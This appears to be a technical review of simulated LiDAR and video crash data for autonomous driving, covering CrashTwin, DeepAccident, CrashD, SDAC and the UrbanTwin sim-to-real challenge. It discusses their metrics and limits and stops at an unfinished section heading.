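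Building the scene is also getting faster. *Instant LiDAR* (2026) predicts the blobs directly from the recording instead of optimizing them for each scene. This takes minutes, and on Waymo's data it is about 70 times faster than NuRec, an existing tool.

The scores are for sweeps very close to the recorded ones. Qian and colleagues held back every tenth of 50 consecutive sweeps for testing, so at 15 metres per second the nearest training sweep would be only 1.5 metres away. A car that swerves into the next lane moves at least twice as far to one side, and its LiDAR starts to hit surfaces that no recorded pulse reached. The team acknowledges that large changes of viewpoint can distort such regions, the same weakness of reconstruction that Waymo points to.

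These methods also do not produce damage. URL-Sim moves each vehicle as a rigid unit, applying the same rotation and shift to all of its blobs. It does let people change shape, using a jointed body model for pedestrians and a small network that learns how cyclists deform. A user could presumably pose the jointed body lying on the road, but its surface would come from a recording of a person walking and would lack any parts the sensor did not capture. *Real2Sim* (2026) proposes a physics-driven, editable form of Gaussian splatting for driving scenes. That is the right direction, because a crash simulator would have to move a car's blobs relative to one another.

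Reconstruction is better suited to the aftermath of a crash. A robotaxi that drives slowly past an overturned truck scans it from the many angles that reconstruction requires, and the truck stays still. A user could then place the reconstructed truck on any other scanned road, at any distance from the sensor. One recording would produce thousands of training scans, though they would all show the same truck.

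### Generative simulators

A generative simulator can create a scene without a recording of it. *LidarDM* (2024) generates a 3D world with moving objects, casts rays into it, and uses a network trained on real scans to remove some of the resulting points. Because the points come from ray casting, each one lies on a surface in the generated world, and a vehicle hides whatever is behind it.

The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, instead starts from Genie 3, a model trained on a huge collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce scans in the format of its own LiDARs. The idea is that general video contains events that no fleet has driven past, and that the model can carry over what it learned from them into 3D. Users can set the car's driving actions, change the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or describe the time of day, the weather or a whole scene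 in words.

Waymo demonstrates the model with scenes such as a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, a reckless driver going off the road, and a vehicle ahead driving into tree branches. None of the driving examples it lists is a collision between two vehicles. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The point clouds look convincing in Waymo's viewer, but outsiders cannot tell how far a generated car is from where a real LiDAR would have placed it, or whether a detector would respond to it as it would to a real scan.

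The model's most promising feature for accident data is that it may be able to use ordinary video. Waymo says it can turn dashcam or phone footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. If this worked on the thousands of public dashcam videos of crashes, it would produce simulated LiDAR scans of real accidents with real damage. The model would still have to estimate every distance from the images and generate everything outside the dashcam's view, including whatever was behind the car. Waymo's published examples are scenic drives in Norway and the American West, not crashes.

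### CrashTwin and the physics of generated crashes

A generative model has no step that enforces the laws of motion. A physics engine calculates an impulse when two vehicles touch, while a video model predicts what usually comes next in its training data. Chen and colleagues built the CrashTwin benchmark to measure how far generated video departs from physics. It contains about 25,000 collisions simulated in CARLA and 12,000 clips of real crashes from the internet. Because the real clips are video, the benchmark tests generated images, not LiDAR scans.

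Each test gives a video model a scene with two vehicles and a description of how they collide. Software then estimates the vehicles' 3D positions and speeds from the generated video and checks them for a quarter of a second on either side of the impact. The momentum error is

|Σmv after − Σmv before| / Σm|v| before

where the sums cover both vehicles and m and v are their masses and velocities. During such a brief impact the tyres have little effect, so the total momentum should barely change. The energy error is the relative increase in kinetic energy, with a maximum of 1. It should be zero, because a collision can only use up kinetic energy.

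| Video | Momentum error | Energy error |
|---|---|---|
| Original crash clips | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Cosmos-Predict2, large version | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Google's Veo 3.1 (on fewer clips) | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Cosmos-Predict2, small version | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| The same small version after training on crashes | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| SkyReel | 0.96 | 0.95 |

All the models do much worse than the original clips. In one Veo 3.1 video, two vehicles nearly stop on impact and then speed up again. In a Seedance video, a police car reverses its direction of spin. Even models with clean, stable images made such mistakes, so a realistic appearance does not show that the physics is realistic. Training on CrashTwin's clips closed about 40% of the small model's momentum gap and half of its energy gap.

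The scores are only approximate because they rely on estimates from video. The original clips should have almost no error. Scoring simulated crashes with exact data from CARLA gave a momentum error of 0.08 and an energy error of zero, but estimating the same quantities from video raised the errors to 0.27 and 0.21. The estimated speeds were off by about four metres per second on average, for vehicles travelling at only 7 to 14 metres per second before the crash.

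A video in which the vehicles never come close enough to count as touching also scores 1 on both measures. This rule may explain much of the table. If 93.5% of SkyReel's videos had no contact and the rest were as good as the original clips, its errors would be 0.96 and 0.95, matching the table. Some of the models may therefore be failing to produce a collision at all, rather than producing one with the wrong physics.

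The software can also give good scores to events that aren't realistic crashes. It counts two vehicles as touching when their centres are within 1.2 times the sum of their half-diagonals, or about six metres for two ordinary cars. Cars passing each other in neighbouring lanes meet that condition, as does a van that drives straight through another vehicle, which happened in a video from the small Cosmos model. If neither vehicle changes speed, total momentum and energy stay the same, so both errors are close to zero. Anyone using these scores to select generated crashes for training would also have to check that the vehicles never overlap.

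Chen and colleagues left out specialized crash generators such as Ctrl-Crash because these take the vehicles' paths as an input, so the physics depends on whoever supplies the paths. That is an advantage for producing accident data, because a physics engine could calculate the paths and a generative model could fill in the sensor data. But the paths only specify where each vehicle's bounding box goes, so the model would still have to generate the damage based on whatever wrecks appeared in its training videos.

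## Simulated crash datasets

Most public datasets of simulated crashes come from engine-based simulators, where a researcher can script a collision and the software labels every object in it exactly. DeepAccident, which Wang and colleagues built in CARLA, and CrashD, which comes from BeamNG, both include LiDAR scans. DeepAccident covers the seconds before a collision and CrashD covers the damaged cars afterwards, so neither follows a crash from beginning to end.

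### How DeepAccident stages a crash

Wang and colleagues took their crash types from a list of common pre-crash situations that NHTSA published in 2007, based on real US crashes. They chose six conflicts between two cars at an intersection:

- One car drives through a red light at a four-way junction.
- One car turns left against a red light at a four-way junction.
- One car turns left across oncoming traffic at a four-way junction.
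- One car turns right and another turns left into the same road at a four-way junction.
- The same two turns meet at a three-way junction.
- One car goes straight on and another turns right into its path at a three-way junction.

They staged each conflict at junctions with traffic lights and at junctions without them, which makes 12 types. To produce a crash, the software works through these steps:

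1. It chooses random starting positions, destinations and maximum speeds for two cars whose planned paths overlap.
2. It calculates the point where the paths cross.
3. It divides each car's distance to that point by its maximum speed, and shifts the starting positions until both cars should arrive at about the same time.
4. It places another car behind each of the two, on the same path.
5. It adds other traffic, pedestrians, weather and a time of day at random, and runs the simulation until a collision happens, the car under study completes its route, or ten seconds have passed.

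For example, a car that starts 40 metres from the crossing point and drives at 10 metres per second arrives after four seconds. A car limited to 8 metres per second has to start 32 metres away to arrive at the same moment. If it also started 40 metres away, it would arrive a second late, when the first car was already 10 metres past that point.

The cars can collide without reaching the crossing point at exactly the same time. If both are 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide and cross at right angles, each blocks the other's path while its centre is within 3.25 metres of the crossing point. The faster car is within that distance for 0.33 seconds before and after it reaches the point, and the slower car for 0.41 seconds. They collide if their arrival times differ by less than about 0.73 seconds.

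This tolerance matters because the cars also react to traffic. A car that slows down for a van may arrive late and strike the other car's rear door instead of its front wing, or hit a different vehicle. Wang and colleagues welcome this because it varies the angles and positions of the impacts. But the cars still follow rules and planned routes, so the crashes don't include drivers hesitating, panicking or falling asleep.

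### What DeepAccident contains

Each of the four cars carries six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR with a 70-metre range, as does a roadside unit mounted three to five metres above the ground. The dataset has 691 scenarios and 57,000 frames, recorded at ten frames a second. Each frame combines the five viewpoints, so there are 285,000 LiDAR sweeps. The dataset takes up about 310 gigabytes. Wang and colleagues could have generated any amount of data but stopped there to keep the size manageable.

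As with real recordings, the data is less varied than the number of sweeps suggests. Many sweeps show the same events, because an average scenario has 82 frames, or just over eight seconds, and five LiDARs scan it from different places.

Wang and colleagues' 691 scenarios include crashes as well as ordinary drives through the same junctions, which a prediction model also needs. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* incorrectly describes all of them as accidents.

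The labels give each object's 3D box, class and movement, and identify the vehicles that collide. *Investigating Traffic Accident Detection Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Skender, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used the roadside images to test whether general-purpose AI models can recognize an accident. The labels were not enough for this test, so the researchers reviewed the scenarios by hand and marked the frames that show an accident. Because some scenarios had unclear labels, they used 100 of them, half with an accident and half without. These scenarios had between 45 and 120 frames. The longest therefore lasted 12 seconds, so the published files do not strictly follow the ten-second limit.

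Sources disagree about whether DeepAccident's crashes involve pedestrians. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) write in *CarlaNCAP* that pedestrians and cyclists appear in the dataset but not in its collisions. This is true of the 12 planned crash types, but Wang and colleagues report that they also kept scenarios in which cars hit crossing pedestrians by chance. In one, a car is about to hit a pedestrian whom the car behind cannot see because the road runs uphill. These accidents arose from random traffic, so nobody chose their speeds or angles to resemble real pedestrian crashes.

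The recording stops at the collision, so the last sweep shows two undamaged cars touching. Running the simulation longer would not produce wrecks, because CARLA's vehicles are rigid.

*Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) makes the more general objection that synthetic datasets lack the complexity and sensor noise of real ones. It discusses DeepAccident but uses a real dataset of ordinary traffic for its experiments.

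### Predicting the simulated collisions

Wang and colleagues' baseline model uses camera images to predict the outlines of all road users, seen from above, over the next two seconds. The software counts an accident whenever two outlines come within a metre of each other. It applies the same rule to the true movements, so a near miss with a 90-centimetre gap also counts as an accident.

A predicted accident is correct if the errors in the positions of the colliding road users add up to less than a set limit. The score, called accident prediction accuracy, is

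APA = average over the limits of TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

where TP is the number of correct predictions, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of accidents missed. The limits are 5, 10 and 15 metres. Suppose that there are 100 accidents and that the model predicts 90, of which 65 are within the limit. That gives 65 / (65 + 12.5 + 17.5), or 0.68. A limit of 15 metres is generous, since it is more than three car lengths.

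| Cameras used | Accident prediction (out of 100) | Object detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| One car | 61.9 | 26.5 |
| That car and the one behind it | 66.8 | 36.3 |
| That car and one on the other path | 67.4 | 36.6 |
| That car and the roadside unit | 68.1 | 36.8 |
| Four cars | 68.9 | 39.0 |
| Four cars and the roadside unit | 69.5 | 40.8 |

A single roadside unit provides 6.2 of the 7.6 points that all the extra viewpoints add. The five-viewpoint model's advantage is about a third larger when the car itself cannot see the road user who is about to crash than when it can.

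The overall score does not show how late the predictions come. The single-car model scored 74.7 one second before a collision, but only 28.7 two seconds before. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, with no delay, can stop within the distance it would have covered in one second only if it is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour or less.

The baseline does not use DeepAccident's LiDAR sweeps, so its scores do not show how well a LiDAR-based model would predict the same crashes. The team's test on real nuScenes images, where training first on DeepAccident improved results slightly, has the same limitation.

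### CrashD and its damaged cars

Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues built CrashD to test whether detectors trained on intact cars recognize damaged ones (*3D-VField*, 2021). They used the BeamNG simulator because its vehicles deform on impact.

For each set of crashes, the simulator drives one vehicle into five cars in turn, repairing the striking vehicle before each impact. One kind of crash hits the front or rear of the car, and the other hits its side. The striking vehicle's starting distance sets its speed, and so whether the damage is light, moderate or hard. The exact angle varies at random. The team ran the crashes separately for ordinary cars and for rare ones, meaning old models and a wedge-shaped sports car. Two kinds of crash, three severities and two kinds of car make 12 categories. Each category has at least 64 sets of five cars, for a total of at least 3,840 crashes.

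The team then placed the damaged cars in an empty car park, 10 to 40 metres from a simulated 64-beam LiDAR configured like the one that recorded KITTI. BeamNG repairs a car whenever a program rotates it, so the team could not turn the wrecks to face the sensor and left out any car whose damage was hidden from it.

The dataset's most valuable feature is that the wrecks were scanned, repaired and scanned again in the same places. The sensor, distance and car are identical in both scans, so any difference in a detector's score must come from the damage.

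CrashD contains 15,340 scenes with 46,936 cars, half of them damaged. The damaged cars come from roughly 3,840 crashes, so each wreck appears about six times on average.

Lehner and colleagues took detectors trained on real KITTI scans and ran them on the simulated cars without further training. The figures are average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.7, for ordinary cars:

| Impact | Severity | PointPillars, before | PointPillars, after | Part-A², before | Part-A², after |
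|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front or rear | Light | 59.6 | 46.5 | 77.9 | 71.1 |
| Front or rear | Moderate | 64.4 | 33.8 | 82.7 | 58.6 |
| Front or rear | Hard | 60.6 | 28.6 | 78.4 | 49.3 |
| Side | Light | 65.5 | 57.9 | 86.6 | 79.7 |
| Side | Moderate | 73.7 | 54.9 | 87.6 | 64.3 |
| Side | Hard | 67.3 | 40.2 | 85.2 | 56.5 |

Across all ordinary cars, damage lowered PointPillars' score from 65.2 to 43.7, SECOND's from 72.7 to 56.7, and that of Part-A², the best of the three detectors tested, from 83.1 to 63.3. Rare cars were hard to detect even when intact, and damage lowered PointPillars' score on them from 34.1 to 22.5.

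These drops reflect poorly fitted boxes, not missed wrecks. When Lehner and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, the share of intact ordinary cars that PointPillars found rose from 74% to 99%, and the share of damaged cars rose from 58% to 98%. For a four-metre car, an IoU between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a box that is roughly 0.7 to 1.3 metres too far forward or back. An error of that size would matter when squeezing past a wreck but would hardly affect a decision to stop behind one.

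Much of the drop also depends on how well the detector detects undamaged simulated cars. KITTI's cars differ in size from CrashD's. When the team rescaled the cars in the training data to match CrashD's average dimensions and trained PointPillars further, it scored 79.4 on intact cars and 72.6 on damaged ones, so damage lowered its score by 6.8 points instead of 21.5. Before the rescaling, many boxes were probably so close to the threshold that a small dent was enough to push them below it.

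The paper mainly proposes deforming the real training scans. The method surrounds a car with a grid of small shifts and adjusts them until the detector fails to recognize the car. It moves each point only along its laser ray and by at most 30 centimetres, so the result still looks like a possible LiDAR scan. Training on these altered cars raised PointPillars from 43.7 to 52.9 on the damaged cars and left its score on KITTI unchanged. Combining this training with the rescaling gave scores of 87.3 on damaged cars and 92.1 on intact ones.

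The method altered only one car in each training scene. Altering every car lowered the score on KITTI from 77.1 to 59.3, presumably because the detector no longer saw normal cars during training. Adding simulated wrecks to a training set could cause the same problem.

In all these tests, the training data is real and the test data is simulated. A company deciding whether to train on simulated crashes would need results from the reverse setup. Comparing each car before and after damage cancels out the flaws of the simulated LiDAR only if they affect both versions equally, and the comparison cannot show whether BeamNG's cars crumple as real ones do. A detector's performance could drop more on real wrecks, which are often surrounded by debris, people and emergency vehicles, or less if the simulated damage is exaggerated.

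CrashD is also no use as a training set by itself, as Lehner and colleagues point out. Its scenes contain only the ground, cars and a few loose parts, so a detector could succeed by labelling everything above the ground as a car. The researchers deliberately left trees and poles out of the car park so that they could measure the effect of shape alone.

### SDAC and the crash scene ahead

*SDAC*, by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, presents a dataset of unusual driving situations simulated in CARLA and recorded with six cameras and a 64-beam LiDAR. One subset of 297 frames imitates what a car might find when it reaches an accident. Each frame has an overturned vehicle and a person lying on the road directly ahead, in clear weather, rain or fog.

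The team trained three camera-based detectors on normal scenes with standing people and tested them on this subset. On lying people, all three scored an AP of 0.3 or less out of 100. Flipping and rotating the training images raised one detector to 21.7 and the other two to only 7.2 and 6.1. On cars, they scored 29.0 to 34.6 without the flipped and rotated images.

Gong and colleagues didn't run LiDAR detectors on the accident scenes because, they explain, these detectors assume a flat world in which boxes never tilt. That is a problem while a car is tumbling. But an upright box with suitable dimensions still fits a car resting on its side or roof, or a person lying down, so a LiDAR test would probably have been possible.

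In simulated scenes without an accident, rain and fog barely changed the LiDAR detectors' scores. PV-RCNN's, for example, went from 92.1 to 92.0. This is little evidence of how the detectors would perform in real weather, where droplets scatter and absorb the pulses. CARLA's weather settings change the camera images but not the LiDAR's signal loss per metre, which stays at its default unless the user alters it.

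The other part of SDAC consists of recordings of about ten seconds that cover seven dangerous situations: a sudden obstacle, an accident ahead, a hidden road user, a driver running a red light, a sudden lane change, a braking car in front and a failure to give way. Gong and colleagues describe each situation in Scenic, a programming language for scenes with random variation. In one example, a person steps out from behind a parked bus. The variables are the distance to the bus, the speeds of the car and the person, and how far away the car is when the person starts to walk. The team searched for combinations of these values that lead to danger.

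### Crash collections in other formats

*LoT-nuScenes* (2024) is the simulated crash dataset that fits most easily into existing research. It stores crashes from CARLA in the nuScenes file format, so software written for nuScenes can read it. It covers six types of crash between vehicles and one with a pedestrian, in three kinds of extreme weather, at three times of day and in five types of location, which allows 315 combinations.

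Gamerdinger and colleagues took the scenarios for CarlaNCAP from the safety tests of Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme. The dataset has 11,000 frames of pedestrians and cyclists on a collision course with a car, recorded by cameras and LiDARs on the car and on 12 roadside units. It contains tests rather than crashes, and the team used only the camera images in its own study. The standard protocol makes results easy to compare but limits variety. For instance, pedestrians always walk at five kilometres per hour.

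Other collections have no LiDAR. The simulated half of CrashTwin, by Chen and colleagues, covers seven types of intersection collision, also drawn from national pre-crash statistics. The ACCIDENT benchmark has 2,211 CARLA clips in the style of surveillance video. *A Modular Zero-Shot Pipeline for Accident Detection, Localization, and Classification* (2026) counts 794 rear-end collisions, 588 head-on collisions, 405 sideswipes, 358 side impacts and only 66 single-vehicle crashes among them.

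ACCIDENT unusually pairs its simulated crashes with 2,027 real ones from traffic cameras. Contestants may train on the simulated clips but must analyse the real ones. According to *Multi-Stage VLM Pipeline for Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Understanding* (2026), when a method applies something it learned from the simulated clips to the real ones, the difference between the two is the main source of error. This evidence is about images, and LiDAR scans might transfer better or worse.

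### Crash types that the designers left out

| Dataset | LiDAR | Deformed vehicles | Aftermath | Pedestrians | Crash types | Tested against real crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAccident | Yes | No | No | A few, hit by chance | 12, all at intersections | No |
| CrashD | Yes | Yes | Yes, in an empty car park | No | Front, rear and side impacts | No |
| SDAC | Yes | No | 297 frames | Yes, some lying on the road | 7 patterns of danger | No |
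| LoT-nuScenes | Probably | No | Unclear | Yes | 6 between vehicles, 1 with a pedestrian | None known |
| CrashTwin, simulated half | No | No | Only just after impact | No | 7, all at intersections | Compared with real video |
| ACCIDENT, simulated half | No | No | Probably | No separate type | 5 | Yes, with real video |
| CARLA Accident Dataset | No | No | No | 6 scenes | 8 categories, mostly rear-end | No |

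The method used to produce the last dataset in the table strongly affected which types of crash it contains. In *Traffic Accident Prediction Without Object Detection for Single-Vehicle Accidents*, Harada, Maruyama and colleagues (2025) collected 600 ten-second camera sequences, each ending at a collision. They produced 427 of these by setting CARLA's autopilot to ignore red lights, pedestrians and other vehicles and to exceed the speed limit by 20% to 100%. Of those 427 crashes, 393 (92%) were rear-end collisions and only four involved a single vehicle.

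To obtain more crashes, the team drove the simulated car with a steering wheel and crashed it themselves. Of the 173 crashes they produced by hand, 84 were into walls or other structures. Three cars left the road, and none of the 600 turned over.

Crashes that involve only one vehicle are rare but severe. Harada and colleagues cite figures showing that they make up 4% of all accidents in Japan and 28% of the fatal ones. They account for 33% of fatal accidents in the European Union and 56% in the United States, although the US figure may include cars that hit pedestrians. DeepAccident's method cannot produce them because it starts from two cars whose paths cross. Their scarcity makes it hard to measure how well a model handles them. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) found that single-vehicle crashes were the main failure of its camera-based warning system on the ACCIDENT clips, but there were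 only 66 of them.

A researcher can correct the proportions of a dataset by reweighting its scenes. Rear-end collisions make up 71% of Harada and colleagues' scenes but would be only about 13% of the airbag crashes in Waymo's human benchmark. Multiplying the weight of each rear-end scene by 0.13 / 0.71, or about 0.18, would bring their share down to 13%, provided the other types are scaled up to match. Reweighting can't help with rollovers, because the dataset has none.

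The intersection crashes in DeepAccident are useful for studying human drivers, but they are a poor match for the crashes that robotaxis still have. Most of Waymo's airbag crashes were front-to-rear or followed an earlier collision. DeepAccident contains no follow-on crashes because every scenario stops at the first impact.

The datasets with LiDAR also lack crashes at motorway speed. In the Munich recordings, one car hit a broken-down van at 180 kilometres per hour. At that speed, DeepAccident's simulated LiDAR, which has a 70-metre range, would first detect the van 1.4 seconds before impact. Adding such a crash to DeepAccident would therefore require a longer-range sensor as well as a new script.

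## Experiments that train on simulated scans and test on real ones

Only a test on real scans can show whether a detector trained on simulated wrecks recognizes real ones. Researchers have run such tests for ordinary traffic after two kinds of training. In mixed training, they add simulated scans to real ones and measure whether the detector improves. In simulation-only training, they use no real scans until the test. Most companies would use mixed training because they have plenty of real traffic scans. But researchers outside the car industry have very few real scans of wrecks, so they would have to train their detectors to recognize wrecks almost entirely on simulated scans.

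### Adding simulated scans to real ones

*A LiDAR Point Cloud Generator* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment that took its scans from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A car drove itself through the game's streets with a virtual LiDAR on its roof. For each laser ray, the game engine returned the point the ray hit and the kind of object there, so every point was correctly labeled. The team used 8,585 of these scans and about 8,000 real ones from KITTI to train a network that decides which points belong to cars.

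The test used 2,791 other KITTI scans. The score is a point-level IoU, which is the number of points the network correctly assigns to cars divided by the number that either the network or the true labels assign to cars.

| Training scans | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, with intensity | 66.7 | 95.4 | 64.6 |
| Real, without intensity | 58.9 | 95.0 | 57.1 |
| Game only | 30.4 | 86.6 | 29.0 |
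| Real without intensity, plus game | 69.6 | 92.8 | 66.0 |

Adding the game scans to real scans without intensity raised the IoU by almost nine percentage points, because the network mistook fewer other things for cars. The real scans in this comparison left out intensity because the game could not simulate it. Compared with training on real scans with intensity, the gain was only 1.4 percentage points. The network trained on the game alone did badly, and about 70% of the LiDAR points it labeled as cars belonged to something else.

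Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented LiDAR Simulator for Autonomous Driving*, kept the streets real and simulated only the road users. The team, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, scanned streets with a surveying instrument, deleted the vehicles and people, and filled the holes. It then inserted 3D models at positions that real road users had occupied in labelled traffic data. Some detectors trained only on 10,000 simulated scans. Others continued on about 3,700 real KITTI scans afterwards. The table gives their average precision on KITTI:

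| Training scans | IoU threshold 0.5 | IoU threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA only | 45.2 | 15.3 |
| Baidu's simulator only | 66.1 | 30.0 |
| Real only | 83.5 | 64.8 |
| CARLA, then real | 84.8 | 65.9 |
| Baidu's simulator, then real | 85.4 | 71.5 |

The CARLA scans added about one point at the stricter threshold, and Baidu's added almost seven. Neither simulator came close to real data when used alone. The result was very different on Baidu's own test set of 20,000 scans from its cars, where the score is an average precision for outlining objects:

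| Training scans | Score |
|---|---|
| 100,000 simulated | 91.0 |
| 16,000 real | 93.3 |
| 100,000 simulated and 1,600 real | 94.1 |
| 100,000 real | 94.4 |
| 100,000 simulated and 100,000 real | 95.3 |

A model trained on 100,000 simulated scans and 1,600 real ones outperformed one trained on 16,000 real scans alone. Adding the same simulated scans to 100,000 real ones improved the score by less than a point. LiDARsim's results followed the same pattern.

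That pattern may not carry over to accident data, because in all these experiments the real and simulated scans showed the same kinds of object, mostly intact vehicles. The detector learned how a car looks to a real sensor from even a small number of real scans, and the simulated ones added variety. If a team adds simulated wrecks to real scans of ordinary traffic, the training data has no real wrecks to correct what the detector learns from the simulated ones.

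Fang and colleagues also found that a network trained on scans with vehicles placed at random on the road scored 66.0, against 83.4 for one trained with positions copied from real traffic. A crash simulator would need realistic positions for wrecks, which ordinary traffic data cannot supply because wrecks come to rest across lanes, against barriers and facing the wrong way. Leaving out the background lowered the score to 1.3, which supports Lehner and colleagues' warning against training on CrashD's empty car park.

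### Training on simulated crash scenes

DeepAccident is the best-known simulated crash dataset whose transfer to real data has been tested. Wang and colleagues trained a camera-based model on DeepAccident, then on nuScenes for five passes through the data, and compared it with the same model trained on nuScenes alone. Adding DeepAccident raised object detection on nuScenes from 32.1 to 34.0 mAP and a motion prediction score from 33.4 to 34.2.

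This result provides little evidence about LiDAR or crashes. The model took only camera images, and nuScenes contains no crashes, so the test measured whether simulated crash scenes help a model handle normal traffic. The test also does not show that the crashes caused the gain. DeepAccident also contains many images of ordinary cars, vans and pedestrians, and an equal number of uneventful CARLA scenes might have helped as much. Wang and colleagues did not report that comparison.

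Cao and Ramezani came closer to testing on a real crash. They had planned to train camera detectors on simulated normal driving, with and without added accident scenes, and test them on 150 frames from each ten-second dashcam clip of a crash. They wanted to measure the first frame in which a detector found the other road user, the share of frames in which it did so, and the number of frames in a row. These measures are sensible because a detector that finds a pedestrian in every third frame may be too unreliable for the car to brake.

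The team published annotated frames from the Uber video, without scores. In these frames, two detectors trained on real and simulated images found the pedestrian earlier than the same detectors trained on real images only. This is one video, and the improvement may have come from the dark scenes in the simulated data rather than the simulated crashes, since the Tempe crash happened at night and KITTI's images show daylight.

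### The UrbanTwin challenge

The most thorough test of simulation-only training was a public contest that Muhammad Shahbaz and Shaurya Agarwal of the University of Central Florida organized in 2026. It used two real junctions, one in Hannover and one on a university campus in Los Angeles, where other researchers had already recorded traffic with roadside LiDARs. For each junction, the organizers provided scans from a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real place. They built the twins in CARLA from satellite images and maps, matching the lanes, the buildings and the position and resolution of the real sensors (Shahbaz and Agarwal, *UrbanTwin*, 2025).

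According to the rules in Shahbaz and Agarwal's *UCF UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge* (2026), a team must train its detector on synthetic scans only, either from the twins or from its own simulator. It then submits the detector's boxes for 50 real frames per site, whose labels the organizers keep secret, together with 50 synthetic frames. The organizers score the boxes for accuracy and the synthetic frames for realism:

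combined score = 0.6 × min(1, mAP / 0.7) + 0.4 × realism

An mAP of 0.7 earns full marks for detection, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Realism is the average of four measures that compare the synthetic frames with 50 hidden real ones. Before comparing them, the scoring program pools all the frames on each side and draws 10,000 points at random. The measures are:

- The Chamfer distance, which takes each point's squared distance to the nearest point in the other set.
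- The earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that points would have to travel to turn one set into the other.
- The maximum mean discrepancy, which is a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution.
- The Fréchet point-cloud distance, which compares only the average position and the spread of the points.

The program converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

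One Hannover entry, *Density-Aligned Synthetic Training and Class-aware Ensemble for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR 3D Detection* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), shows how the parts combine. Its detector trained on synthetic scans had an mAP of 0.1258. Dividing that by 0.7 gives 0.1797, and multiplying the result by 0.6 gives 0.108.

For realism, the synthetic frames had an earth mover's distance of 1.857 metres, which scores 0.629 on a scale where zero metres scores 1 and five metres scores 0. The other three realism measures were all above 0.99, so the average was 0.9035, which adds 0.361 to the combined score. Realism therefore accounts for more than three-quarters of the combined score of 0.469 (0.108 + 0.361), and the same frames would have scored 0.361 even with a detector that found nothing.

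The organizers ran the contest at a computer vision conference workshop and then again as part of the IEEE Big Data conference. These are the scores of six entries:

| Site | Team | Contest | mAP | Realism | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover | Luo and colleagues | Workshop | 0.126 | 0.904 | 0.469 |
| Hannover | Upganlawar | Workshop | 0.133 | 0.913 | 0.479 |
| Hannover | Chen and Kuo (first) | Big Data | 0.205 | 0.947 | 0.554 |
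| Los Angeles | Luo and colleagues | Workshop | 0.452 | 0.887 | 0.742 |
| Los Angeles | Chen and Kuo (fifth) | Big Data | 0.501 | 0.951 | 0.810 |
| Los Angeles | Kumar and Soni (joint first) | Big Data | 0.600 | 0.951 | 0.895 |

Four 2026 papers describe the entries: Upganlawar's *Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection*, Chen and Kuo's *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, Kumar and Soni's *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)*, and *Multi-source Collaborative Training and Class-aware Fusion for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR 3D Detection* by Luo's team in Los Angeles.

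### Realistic scans and poor detection

Chen and Kuo's synthetic frames scored 0.947 for realism at Hannover, almost the same as the 0.949 from a comparison of two sets of real frames from that site. Yet their detector reached an mAP of only 0.205 there. In Los Angeles, the realism score was almost the same, but the mAP was more than twice as high. Luo and colleagues had a lower realism score in Los Angeles than in Hannover, but their mAP in Los Angeles was more than three times as high.

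Individual objects barely affect the realism score. A real car within 20 metres has roughly 400 to 460 points in a test frame of 50,000, or just under 1%. The program draws 10,000 points from 50 frames, an average of 200 per frame, so about two would lie on that car, too few to show whether it is intact, crushed or upside down.

Chen and Kuo conclude from an experiment that such realism scores reveal little about objects. They divided the junction into cells a metre square and 40 centimetres high, and counted how many points real scans had in each cell. They then filled each cell with the same share of points as in the real scans, using the twin's own points where there were enough and scattering the rest at random inside the cell. This raised the realism score from 0.589 to 0.947, although only about 29% of the points came from the twin and the random points within a cell didn't form the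 shape of any object.

The frames submitted for realism scoring also differed from those used to train the detectors. Luo and colleagues prepared the two sets separately because detection benefits from variety, whereas the realism score rewards overall similarity. Upganlawar read the scoring program and noticed that one of the four measures depends on only nine numbers, the averages and covariances of the points' coordinates. Stretching and shifting the synthetic clouds to match these numbers improved the score but did not help the detector.

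Simulated accidents could have a similar problem. Even if simulated crash scans match real traffic scans in density and range, a developer still may not know whether a detector would respond to the simulated wrecks as it would to real ones.

### Why Hannover was harder

The contest scores seven kinds of object at Hannover and three in Los Angeles, where vans and buses count as trucks and cyclists count as pedestrians. Since mAP gives every class the same weight, a few rare classes with scores near zero drag it down. Upganlawar's detector had the following results:

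| Class at Hannover | AP | Labelled objects in the 50 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.643 | 1,258 |
| Person | 0.149 | 512 |
| Bicycle | 0.078 | 82 |
| Van | 0.032 | 79 |
| Motorcycle | 0.020 | 27 |
| Truck | 0.011 | 192 |
| Bus | 0.000 | 25 |

For cars, the results at the two sites are fairly close. Kumar and Soni reached an AP of 0.756 for vehicles in Los Angeles, 0.595 for trucks and 0.450 for pedestrians. A detector trained on simulation alone can therefore find ordinary cars at a fixed junction fairly well, but it does much worse on people and rare objects, which matter most in accident data.

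Some of the failures at Hannover come from problems with the real labels. Upganlawar inspected 11 objects labelled as buses and found that two were buses, eight were the size of a bicycle or motorcycle, and one was the size of a car. Chen and Kuo examined 100 other frames from the same recording session and found that a third of the "person" boxes were the size of a cyclist with a bicycle. About 21% of the car labels and 36% of the truck labels contained no points in the thinned scans that the contest uses. A detector trained on real data would also do poorly on those labels, so the sim-to-real gap does not explain all of the difference between 0.205 and a good score.

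### What the Hannover winner corrected

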